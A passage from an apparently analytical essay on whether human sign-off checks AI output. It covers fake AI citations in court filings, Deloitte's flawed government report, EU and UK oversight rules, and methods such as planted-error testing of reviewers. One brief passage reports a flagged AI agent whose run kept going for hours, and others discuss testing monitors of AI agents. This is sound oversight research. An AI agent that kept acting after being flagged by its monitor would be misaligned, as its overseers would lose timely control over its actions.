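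If the reporting is right, the doctors had the training and the authority to check but no time to open a patient's file. That left the checking to patients, who could appeal. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the system in 2014, it expected about 5% of patients to appeal, according to a document the reporters describe. A patient who didn't appeal could have to pay the bill, even if the refusal was wrong.

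### A government report with invented sources

Nobody disputes that Deloitte's review for Australia's employment department contained errors. The department paid the consultancy about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss appointments or other obligations, and published the review in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who studies health and welfare law, noticed that some of the sources didn't exist. One was a book attributed to a law professor at the same university, on a subject outside her field. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

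In October 2025 the department published Deloitte's corrected report, which disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte also agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department told the Associated Press that Deloitte had confirmed that some footnotes and references were incorrect. Deloitte didn't answer when the news agency asked whether AI had produced the errors. AI is by far the most likely explanation, but this is an inference.

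The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations hadn't changed, but Rudge argued that nobody could trust recommendations based on such a flawed method. Both could be partly right. A conclusion can be sound even if its footnotes are fake, but a reader can't easily tell whether it is.

Several people at Deloitte could have discovered that the book didn't exist by searching a library catalogue, and so could the department's staff before they published the review. Instead, an outsider with no duty to check found the problem. Deloitte refunded part of its fee, and taxpayers paid the rest for a report that had needed correcting.

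### Fake cases in a judge's order

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and language models sometimes invent decisions that sound plausible. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty after lawyers submitted fake decisions from ChatGPT and then stood by them. A citation is one of the easiest things in legal work to check, because the lawyer who signs the filing, the opposing lawyer and the judge can each look it up in a legal database in a minute or two. But in two Georgia cases, the judge missed fake citations and they ended up in the court's own order.

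In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Judge Watkins (2025) describes a trial court order that refused to reopen a divorce case and relied on two cases that don't exist. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order. According to the Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to draft their orders. A judge who signs such a draft is in much the same position as an adviser who approves a proposal that software wrote.

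The wife pointed out the order's two fake cases on appeal. The husband's lawyer responded with a brief in which 11 of 15 citations were fake or irrelevant, including one supporting a request for legal fees. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most the law allowed. The court made no finding about who or what had put the fake cases into the order, and said it could only speculate that AI had written the brief. The wife got a new hearing, 20 months after she first asked to reopen the case.

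In the second case, the lawyer admitted using AI, according to the Supreme Court of Georgia's May 2026 decision in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*. Payne, who was serving a life sentence for murder, asked for a new trial. The trial judge refused in an order that a prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, had largely written. At least nine of the order's citations were to cases that didn't exist or didn't support the point they were cited for.

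The state's chief justice asked Leslie about the citations at a hearing in March 2026. Leslie said that her draft had been revised and that she didn't believe it had contained the citations. But The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that the trial judge had signed the order as drafted. Leslie later acknowledged that she had used AI to write the order and the briefs and hadn't verified the citations it generated.

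The Supreme Court of Georgia barred Leslie from practising before it for six months, ordered her to take 12 extra hours of training, and admonished her and the district attorney's office. Law360's *Ga. Prosecutor Suspended Over AI Errors In Murder Case* (2026) reports that the office had already suspended her and complained to the State Bar. Two justices dissented from the criticism of the office because they thought a district attorney must be able to rely on her staff. The court didn't sanction the trial judge. It cancelled the order, required a new one that neither side's lawyers had written, and urged trial judges to review drafts carefully in case AI had helped write them. Payne, who was not at fault for the citations, had to wait for a new ruling.

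The person who signs a document isn't always fined for its errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* covers a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules through a brief that cited legal authorities invented by AI. One was the local counsel, a lawyer who typically files documents in a court for lawyers based elsewhere. He had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility for its errors. The judge issued $3,000 sanctions against the other two lawyers but did not sanction him.

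Judges can also penalize an individual without penalizing the firm. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the commentator Markus Brinsa describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed a document that cited real cases but included quotations that didn't exist. When someone pointed out the problem, he deleted the quotation marks but still misdescribed what the judges had decided. The firm had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff, and the judge imposed no penalty on it, but the lawyer had to pay $2,500 himself.

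### Have the sanctions worked?

Lawyers who file fake citations can lose money, their reputation and sometimes the right to practise. If personal responsibility makes professionals check AI output, the legal profession is a good place to look for the effect.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted the entries involving US lawyers and found 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October. The numbers rose despite the penalty in *Mata v. Avianca* and the many that followed. But lawyers' use of AI also grew quickly over those years, and the rise might have been steeper without sanctions.

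The most recent quarterly figures are lower. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) puts the database's worldwide total at 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases for the first quarter of the year, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. At that pace, the fourth-quarter total would be about 200.

Some of this fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. In late December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* put the total at an estimated 712. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the current total leaves about 940 from earlier years, so he has apparently added more than 200 older cases since then. The third quarter has only 86 fewer cases than the first, a gap that late additions could close. The database also counts decisions, which can come months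 after the filings they concern.

Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the fall. If he is right, lawyers haven't necessarily become better at catching errors, because the software may be making fewer of them. He also thinks the problem is smaller than the attention it gets suggests.

Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would better test whether sanctions work. Of the 1,492 US entries that Vaquill found, 885 involve people who represent themselves and 587 involve a lawyer. Both groups use similar chatbots, but only lawyers have a licence to lose. If cases fell much faster among lawyers, sanctions would probably be part of the reason, though lawyers may also have moved to better tools.

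The penalties may be too small to change lawyers' behavior much. Vaquill found dollar amounts in 158 of the entries involving US lawyers. These amounts include orders to pay the other side's fees, and the median was $3,000 and the largest about $110,000. Only 116 of the 587 entries record a professional sanction. A lawyer deciding whether to check will also discount the penalty by the chance that nobody notices the error. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who was caught, promised not to repeat the mistake, and then repeated it.

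Courts also reward candour. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming. Such leniency is sensible because a quick confession limits the damage, but it also slightly lowers the expected penalty for careless filing by a lawyer who plans to confess if caught.

A fall in fake cases doesn't mean that AI errors in court filings have fallen as much. Many of the bad citations in the Payne case were to real decisions that didn't support the point they were cited for. Someone has to read the decision to find that kind of error, so judges and opposing lawyers probably miss more of them than they do fake cases.

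### Blaming too much and blaming too little

Responsibility can fail in two opposite ways. One is the moral crumple zone described earlier, in which a person takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts put much of the blame on the operators, who had acted on misleading information.

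The prosecutor in the Payne case wasn't in a moral crumple zone, because she chose to use the software and could have looked up the cases. The local counsel in Delaware was closer to being in one. He received the brief too late to check it properly, but he could have refused to file it. A Cigna doctor who lost their licence over one wrong refusal would be a mixed case. The doctor would have chosen to click, but the company would have designed a process in which clicking was normal.

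Rubel, Castro and Pham describe the opposite failure in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). In *agency laundering*, a party acts through a technology or process and then lets it stop others from demanding an account of the results. In one of their examples, an algorithm scores teachers. A school district that dismisses a teacher over a low score can present the decision as the output of a neutral formula, even though the district chose the formula and decided how much it should count. A firm that lets an AI choose funds isn't laundering its agency if it answers openly for the choices.

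Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Before a Canadian tribunal in 2024, the airline in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$800.

A firm that uses a professional as an intermediary can point to a person as well as a system. It can also pass AI output on under the professional's name so that it seems to have been checked when it was not. This plain *laundering* makes the output more credible, whereas agency laundering protects whoever is behind it. A single signature could do both. If the allegations against Cigna are true, a doctor's name made a mismatch between two codes look like a medical judgement and gave the company a doctor to point to if anyone complained.

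The same arrangement can make approval a formality and shift blame to the person who approves. Suppose a software company's terms of use require a professional to check every output, and an advice firm then gives one adviser forty drafts to approve by the evening. If a client loses money, the software company and the firm can both blame the adviser, even though the company controlled the quality of the drafts and the firm controlled the time for checking them.

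### Less punishment for acting through someone else

Involving an intermediary seems to reduce blame, at least in the laboratory. In Coffman's *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (2011), one player could keep money from a poorer player directly, or hand the decision to an intermediary for a price. Another player, who had no stake in the outcome, could then punish the first. These punishers were more lenient when an intermediary was involved, even though the poorer player ended up with less money as a result. This held even when the intermediary was completely passive.

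An adviser who approves drafts without reading them most resembles the passive intermediary. Such an adviser does nothing to protect the client, but may still reduce the client's anger at the firm. Coffman also found that people gave less credit for a charitable gift when an intermediary was more prominent, so intermediaries seem to weaken praise as well as blame.

Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012) gives some idea of who gets blamed. Participants could punish both the person who delegated a decision and the person who then made it. When the decision-maker chose an unfair division of money, participants mostly punished the decision-maker and largely spared the delegator.

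Neither experiment involved AI, and the sums were small. Courts also have rules that make it harder to avoid liability by acting through an intermediary. An employer is usually liable for an employee's negligence at work, regardless of a jury's sympathies. But most clients never go to court, and who they complain to may depend on the kind of instinct these experiments measured.

### When a warning to the professional is enough

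Under the *learned intermediary doctrine*, which most US states follow, the maker of a prescription drug meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor instead of the patient. Judges reason that the doctor knows both the drug and the patient, and can judge whether the drug suits the patient. If the maker warned the doctor properly and the doctor ignored the warning, the patient may have a claim against the doctor but usually not against the maker. If the warning was inadequate, the maker can still be liable.

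Courts have been less willing to let a manufacturer rely on the doctor when the doctor's judgement plays little part in what the patient receives. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man had received a polio vaccine at a mass clinic where no doctor assessed him individually. A federal appeals court held that the manufacturer had to see that the warning reached people like him directly. In 1999, New Jersey's highest court also made an exception for drugs that companies advertise to patients.

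A company that sells AI to financial advisers might argue that the adviser is a learned intermediary too. But the doctrine grew up around drugs and medical devices, and the analogy has weaknesses. A drug's label lists particular side effects, often with their frequencies, and the patients at risk, while a warning that "outputs may contain errors" gives an adviser almost no idea where to look. An adviser who approves forty drafts in an evening is also more like the mass clinic than like a doctor who examines each patient.

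### When the score counts as the decision

The EU's Court of Justice has been more willing to look past the human intermediary. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score that predicts whether a person will repay. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and said the details were a trade secret.

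EU data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they significantly affect a person. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and the agency, which could explain it, would say it hadn't made the decision.

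The ruling prevents a firm from avoiding the rules on automated decisions just by having an employee approve what the software has effectively decided. It doesn't ban such scores. A firm can still make automated decisions if, for example, the person has explicitly consented or the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person then generally has the right to human intervention and to contest the result.

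It's less clear how the ruling applies to investment advice, because a client can turn down a proposal, while a borrower can't overrule a lender's refusal. The ruling has more obvious consequences for a firm that uses AI to decide which clients to accept or which insurance claims to pay.

### Article 14 and its new date

The EU's AI Act is meant to make human oversight work in the first place. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

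These duties correspond fairly well to the conditions for oversight set out at the start, but they don't guarantee a result. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or a maximum number of outputs per reviewer. Naito points out that Article 14 is based on the assumption that reviewers will have the capacity to examine what they approve, whatever the volume.

The rules don't yet apply to most high-risk systems. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains that high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III now have until 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment, employment and education among the postponed uses. Annex III also covers the pricing of life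 and health insurance but not investment advice, so a tool that drafts proposals for a financial adviser would probably remain outside Article 14 even after the new date.

### The Mills Review

The UK has no equivalent of Article 14 for financial firms. The FCA relies on general rules such as the Consumer Duty, and on the Senior Managers Regime, under which firms assign each important area of the business to a named senior manager. That manager is personally accountable for taking "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches of the rules. In January 2026 the FCA asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change retail financial services, and the result came out in July.

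Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, distinguishes five roles for the human and assesses how well the Senior Managers Regime would work in each.

| Human's role | What the AI does | How the regime holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Works well |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the human | Works well |
| Consultant | Recommends, and the human decides | Works well, but the human may need to challenge the output effectively |
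| Approver | Prepares actions for the human to authorise | Accountability stays clear, but oversight becomes harder |
| Observer | Acts within set limits while the human monitors | Firms will struggle to show meaningful human control |

An adviser who signs off a finished proposal is roughly an approver, and Mills expects the difficulties to start with that role. The review calls human oversight important but "not a simple safeguard", because it weakens when reviewers are overloaded, lack the right information or rely too readily on the AI. Mills wants firms to decide where they need human approval, what reviewers should see and how to record reviewers' challenges to the AI's output.

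The Mills review recommends that the FCA clarify what counts as reasonable steps and expect firms to keep testing their systems after launch, but it doesn't propose new rules on who is responsible. No firm that responded wanted to change the accountability model, though many were unsure how to comply with it as they automate more. The review also raises the possibility that the regulator couldn't identify anyone who was responsible in practice for an AI's decision.

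The FCA's board and executive will decide what to do with these recommendations. The FCA responded warmly and said that relying on the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime is critical to keeping pace. In *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), A&O Shearman expects both regimes to stay as they are, with some clarification for more autonomous AI, and says a publication on good and poor practice is due later in 2026.

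The Senior Managers Regime has one clear advantage over rules that cover only the person who signed, because senior managers can decide how many drafts each adviser gets and what information comes with them. A regulator can ask the manager to justify giving an adviser forty drafts in an evening when the manager could have assigned ten.

### Is an answerable human worth having anyway?

Even if an adviser catches almost none of an AI's errors, there is a reasonable case for keeping that person in place, because someone then answers for the advice. Mills cites the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, as saying that nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system because it has no legal personality. In research for the Mills Review, about 26% of UK consumers said they trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but few realised that the formal routes to compensation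 wouldn't apply.

The client of a regulated adviser is better protected. They can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service or go to court. UK advice firms must carry professional indemnity insurance, so compensation doesn't depend entirely on how much money the firm has. Insurers that expect to pay for errors also have a reason to ask how a firm checks its drafts, and to charge more if the checks seem poor. A regulator can ban an adviser who repeatedly approves bad advice, which protects future clients.

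To estimate roughly what compensation could be worth, suppose 1,000 clients receive advice, 2% of it is wrong, and each wrong recommendation costs the client $10,000. If the adviser catches none of these errors, the clients lose $200,000 in total. If a quarter of the 20 affected clients notice the error and recover their full loss, they get back $50,000, or $50 for each of the 1,000 clients.

An adviser who caught a quarter of the errors would also save clients $50,000, but would do so by preventing losses, whereas compensation moves them to the firm and its insurer. Clients eventually pay for much of that compensation through higher fees. It is still valuable, as any insurance is, because losing the money for a house hurts far more than paying a slightly higher fee each year. But it helps only the clients who discover the error, and someone whose savings grow a little too slowly for 20 years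 may never find out about it, let alone prove it.

One objection is that none of this strictly requires a human reviewer. The passenger who relied on Air Canada's chatbot got his money back even though no employee had approved its answer. A legislature could make every firm that gives AI advice liable for errors and require it to carry insurance, and a regulator could withdraw the firm's licence. Clients could then seek compensation in much the same way, without paying for an adviser who catches very few errors.

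A person held responsible for an error has something to lose that a company can't easily treat as a business expense. Mills makes this argument for the Senior Managers Regime. A firm rushing to adopt AI might accept fines as a cost of growth, but a manager whose own career is at stake has more reason to slow it down. The argument is much stronger for a senior manager than for the adviser who approves the AI's drafts. If a regulator strikes off an adviser who had forty drafts to approve by the evening, the firm can hire a replacement and assign the same workload.

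Naming one responsible person can also lead everyone else to check less carefully. The two dissenting justices in the Payne case thought a district attorney was entitled to rely on her staff, and many trial judges rely on lawyers to draft their orders. Each of these people has a sensible reason not to repeat someone else's work. But if the person they all rely on hasn't checked, nobody catches the error, and the series of formal approvals makes it look better supported than it is.

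On balance, keeping an answerable human seems worthwhile where errors are serious, clients can discover them, and a tool alone would leave clients with no one to claim against. But this is an argument about compensation, and a client told that a professional "stands behind" the advice may easily take that as a promise that the professional has checked it.

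## Arrangements that make checking more likely to work

A firm that wants an adviser's approval to be a real check can change what the adviser sees, the order in which they see it, and how many drafts they have to review. The trials below again involve doctors, radiographers and other reviewers rather than financial advisers.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Before showing advisers the draft, the firm could ask them to write down a few conclusions of their own, such as how much the client can afford to put into shares and what large withdrawals are coming. This should raise the chance that an adviser who checks a draft finds the error, which is one of the three factors in the catch rate. For example, an adviser who has just written that the client needs money for a house in eight months is likely to notice if the draft puts $60,000 into shares.

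Making people think before they accept an AI's answer, for example by having them commit to their own judgement first, doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews experiments with such methods. In one-off decisions, they have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, but three of them failed in an experiment on psychiatric violence risk with 373 participants. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-ray examinations before seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy still fell by 4.8 percentage points after they saw wrong feedback, and students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points.

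*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of whether 70 US physicians did better answering before or after seeing an AI's analysis. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85% on written cases and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI was good at these cases, so the trial shows how much judging first can lower scores when the AI is usually right, but not how many AI errors it catches.

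One reason for this drawback is that people tend to stick to an answer they have already given. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. People kept their answer 80% of the time when they were right and the AI disagreed, but switched only 34% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. Judging before seeing the AI's answer may therefore lead people to catch more of its errors but also to override more of its correct answers.

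Physicians who answered first also spent about a minute more per case, or a minute and a half more among those who followed the instructions. Everett and colleagues saw signs that the physicians' answers had influenced the AI's supposedly independent analysis, because the physicians had entered their answers in the same chat. A firm should therefore keep the adviser's notes from the AI until the AI has finished its draft.

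### Sending only some outputs for full review

A firm can save time by focusing review on drafts that are doubtful or could do serious harm. This can also raise the share of errors caught if those drafts contain most of the errors.

The best large trial of this approach is MASAI, which randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard breast screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1–9 and two read those that scored 10.

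Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last round.

| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
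| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. There were 12% fewer interval cancers with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the headline claim that AI reduced them is too strong. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening wasn't more than 20% worse, and it showed this. The rise in the share of cancers found is statistically significant.

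At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial supports reducing human attention for some cases but not eliminating it. The trial also can't separate the benefit of using AI to choose which scans got two readers from the benefit of having it mark suspicious areas. The AI's score measured the risk of cancer, not the risk that the AI was wrong. A firm that copied this approach might send large or irreversible investments to two advisers, which would help with costly errors but not necessarily with the recommendations the AI was most likely to get wrong.

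The earlier adviser checked 600 of 1,000 drafts, and 77 clients got wrong advice. Suppose the firm instead selects 300 drafts for checking, and these contain 70 of the AI's 100 errors. With the same skill, the adviser corrects about 38 errors and introduces errors into about 4 correct drafts, so 66 clients get wrong advice after half as many checks. A random selection of 300 drafts would contain only about 30 errors, and the adviser would correct about 16 of them.

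Reviewing only selected drafts saves more work when the system is better at identifying its own doubtful outputs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make both 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A firm also needs to check a random sample of the unselected drafts, or it won't learn about errors the AI makes confidently.

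### Putting the source beside the claim

If a draft shows a fund's annual charge next to the relevant line of the fund's own document, the adviser can check it in seconds, which should raise the chance of finding a factual error. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A link to a 90-page prospectus probably wouldn't save the adviser enough effort to help.

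The browser-agent experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of presenting the evidence. Participants recognized 65% of wrong answers as wrong when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, 52% when they saw text with clickable sources, and 39% when they saw a flowchart. There were only 12 participants and each display came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. Reviewing the list took about 525 seconds per task, compared with about 390 for the text with sources.

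One participant complained that citations made people follow the agent's path and left them unable to check its work against other sources. The adviser's screen should therefore also list what the AI assumed and what it couldn't find.

The main drawback, apart from the work of building the display, is false confidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident even as they missed defects. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the defects.

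### A second reviewer or a second AI

A second person can catch errors in a draft that the first one misses, but only if they read it. The Indian insurance audits found only weak evidence that merely mentioning a competing agent improves advice.

Berger and colleagues tested an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In a simulation using existing decisions, this arrangement was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing one person the AI's advice. It needed the second person in 22–49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

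This method mainly reduces wrong overrides. Compared with ordinary AI advice, the final answer was right 10.4 percentage points more often when the AI was right and 11.9 points less often when the AI was wrong. The method was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. By a rough calculation from these figures, it would stop being better if missing an AI error did more than about three times as much harm as a wrong override. It also doesn't catch errors that the first person and the AI both make.

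A second AI is cheaper and can read every draft. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so using several different systems helped a lot. The seven errors they all missed were omissions.

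Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which matter more as the first AI improves. Suppose a second AI catches 71% of errors but also flags 5% of correct drafts. If 10 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, it flags about 7 of them along with about 50 correct ones. Only about one in eight flagged drafts is actually wrong, so an adviser may soon start dismissing the flags.

The second AI also needs access to the sources. In a test by Lijo, an AI reviewer looked for wrong figures planted in drafts based on company accounts. It caught a third of them when it could look up one line of the accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine lines.

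Over time, advisers can lose the skill of checking if they stop practising it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that cuts back on practice because its automated checker is so good. People and checker together catch 99.3% of errors, but when the checker first fails, people alone catch only 21.5%. With a weaker checker, the organisation keeps up more practice, and people catch 86.8% of errors with the checker and 75.0% when it first fails. These numbers are illustrative, but the paper also cites an observational study of colonoscopy. After doctors began using AI to help find growths, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4%. Something other than lost skill may explain part of that fall. Regular reviews without the second AI would keep advisers in practice and show whether their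 skills were slipping.

### Protected time and pay that doesn't depend on volume

Setting aside time for review raises the share of drafts that advisers check. The firm also has to cap the number of drafts at what advisers can review in that time, or some will still go out unchecked. As a result, each adviser produces fewer proposals or the firm needs more advisers.

Adding reviewers may work better for advice firms, which can choose how many clients to take on, than for courts or patent offices. Naito argues that review capacity can't keep up where anyone can submit AI-written material, but may keep up where an institution controls its own caseload.

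How advisers are paid affects whether they use the time to check. An adviser on a salary, with hours set aside for checking, loses no income by doing it, so most of the $50 cost in the earlier example disappears. But they may still prefer to finish early, and a salary gives them no particular reason to check carefully. The case for these changes rests on economic reasoning and older evidence from outside AI, such as the finding that patent examiners searched less when they had less time.

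### Power to refuse, and somewhere to report errors

An adviser who can't change or stop a draft can't correct any of the errors they find, so their catch rate is zero. The power to change or stop a draft also has to take effect quickly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run didn't stop for another two and a half hours.

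This power also leads to more wrong overrides. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached the wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* found that clinicians with AI help included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. Clinicians rarely abandoned a right answer after seeing the AI's, so most of the gap between them and GPT-5 probably came from good suggestions they didn't use. A firm can limit wrong overrides by letting advisers put any draft on hold but asking for a specific reason before they change it, such as a figure that doesn't match its source or a fact the AI didn't have.

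Reporting errors to the AI's maker could lower the AI's error rate and so help clients whose advisers would have missed the same errors. If the tool misreads one provider's pension statements, one report could lead to a fix for every firm using the tool. As the AI improves, though, its error rate may fall below the adviser's break-even point for checking.

A reporting route is useful only if someone acts on the reports. The closest evidence comes from airport security rather than AI. GAO's *TSA Improved Covert Testing but Needs to Conduct More Risk-Informed Tests* (2019), a report by the US Congress's audit office, reviewed what happened to nine security weaknesses that Transportation Security Administration (TSA) inspectors had submitted to a process set up in 2015 to fix them. By September 2018, TSA had formally resolved none of them, and in some cases it had taken up to seven months just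 to assign an office to start work. An AI maker should at least give each report an owner and a deadline, and tell the adviser what happened.

### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A firm usually can't count the errors its advisers miss, because it doesn't know about them. But it can plant errors and count how many of those they miss. Someone independent of the adviser copies a real draft and introduces an error, perhaps by changing a fund's charge from 0.1% to 0.9% or leaving out the client's third pension. The altered copy then joins the adviser's queue, where it looks like any other draft. The system records whether the adviser corrects the error or misses it, and if the adviser approves the altered copy, the system blocks it before it reaches the client. Either way, the adviser then reviews the real draft.

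Airports have done something similar for more than 20 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the introduction of Threat Image Projection, which displays fictional weapons on baggage screeners' X-ray monitors and records how they respond. Officials hoped it would also make screeners more diligent. According to the TSA web page *Covert Testing*, the system has tens of thousands of these images, which can appear in real carry-on bags at any time of day.

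The airport system shows that planting errors during live work is practical, but not how well it works. TSA doesn't publish the catch rates, and GAO's *TSA Should Ensure Testing Data Are Complete and Fully Used* (2016) found the data were incomplete every year from 2009 to 2014. Software problems had prevented some airports from reporting results, and TSA hadn't analysed the results nationally.

Pistillo and colleagues propose using planted errors to test the people who review AI agents' work inside AI companies. Companies have already tested their automated monitors this way, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers.

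Suppose a firm plants 50 errors and its advisers catch 31. The catch rate is 62%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 74%. So the firm can be fairly sure that its advisers don't catch 90% of errors like these, but not that they catch more than half. If they caught 124 of 200, the rate would still be 62%, but the interval would narrow to about 55% to 68%. Fifty errors per adviser are too few to rank individuals, since an adviser who caught 25 might be just as good as one who caught 31. If one draft in 40 contains a planted error, an adviser who reviews 40 drafts a week would take 50 weeks to see 50 planted errors, while a team of ten would take five.

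The 62% figure covers all three steps of the catch rate but doesn't count wrong overrides. Gan and Gan point out that a reviewer who rejected every draft would appear to catch every error, so the firm also has to count false alarms on drafts it knows are correct.

Signal detection theory combines the two rates in an index, d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts each percentage into a position on the bell curve. An adviser who catches 62% of errors and objects to 5% of correct drafts scores about 1.95. One who catches 62% but objects to 30% of correct drafts scores about 0.83 and is much worse at telling wrong drafts from correct ones. In an example by Gan and Gan, a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, precise enough to distinguish these two advisers.

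A firm can also use the catch rate to estimate how many real errors reach clients. If advisers corrected 12 real AI errors during the test and caught 62% of the planted ones, there were probably about 19 real errors (12/0.62), so about 7 reached clients. The ends of the catch rate's interval give a range of about 4 to 13. These estimates assume that the planted errors were as hard to find as the real ones. If advisers caught only 31% of real errors, about 27 reached clients.

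That assumption is the biggest weakness of the method. Misquoted charges are easy to plant and find. If advisers catch 62% of them but only 10% of recommendations that chase past winners, and real errors are evenly split between the two, the true catch rate is 36%. A firm should plant several kinds of error, report the catch rate for each, and use careful audits of real drafts to estimate how common each kind is. As with tests on old client files, the people who choose the errors shouldn't all share the advisers' beliefs.

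The result will also be too high if advisers know or suspect they are being tested, a problem Pistillo and colleagues expect with human reviewers. Keeping the timing secret helps, but even secret tests can change behaviour. If 1% of the AI's drafts are wrong and the firm plants errors in another 2%, advisers see three times as many errors as they otherwise would. That may make them more alert, which is good for clients, but the measured rate would then apply only while the planting continues.

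Independent testers should also run the programme. In a separate TSA programme, undercover testers tried to take prohibited items through checkpoints. TSA concluded in 2015 that its recorded pass rates probably overstated screeners' true performance, and in 2019 GAO still had doubts about tests run by airport staff. The manager of an advice branch would have a similar interest in a good score.

Testing advisers with planted drafts has modest drawbacks. Reviewing 50 drafts at half an hour each takes 25 hours of advisers' time, and a deliberately wrong recommendation could reach a client if the blocking system fails. The firm should tell advisers that it runs such tests, even if it doesn't say when, because secret tests could damage their trust in the firm.

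### Records that help tell checking from formality

Most firms can start with records that their software already keeps or could easily keep.

| Record | What it can reveal | Why it fails alone |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the draft | A draft can sit open while the adviser does something else |
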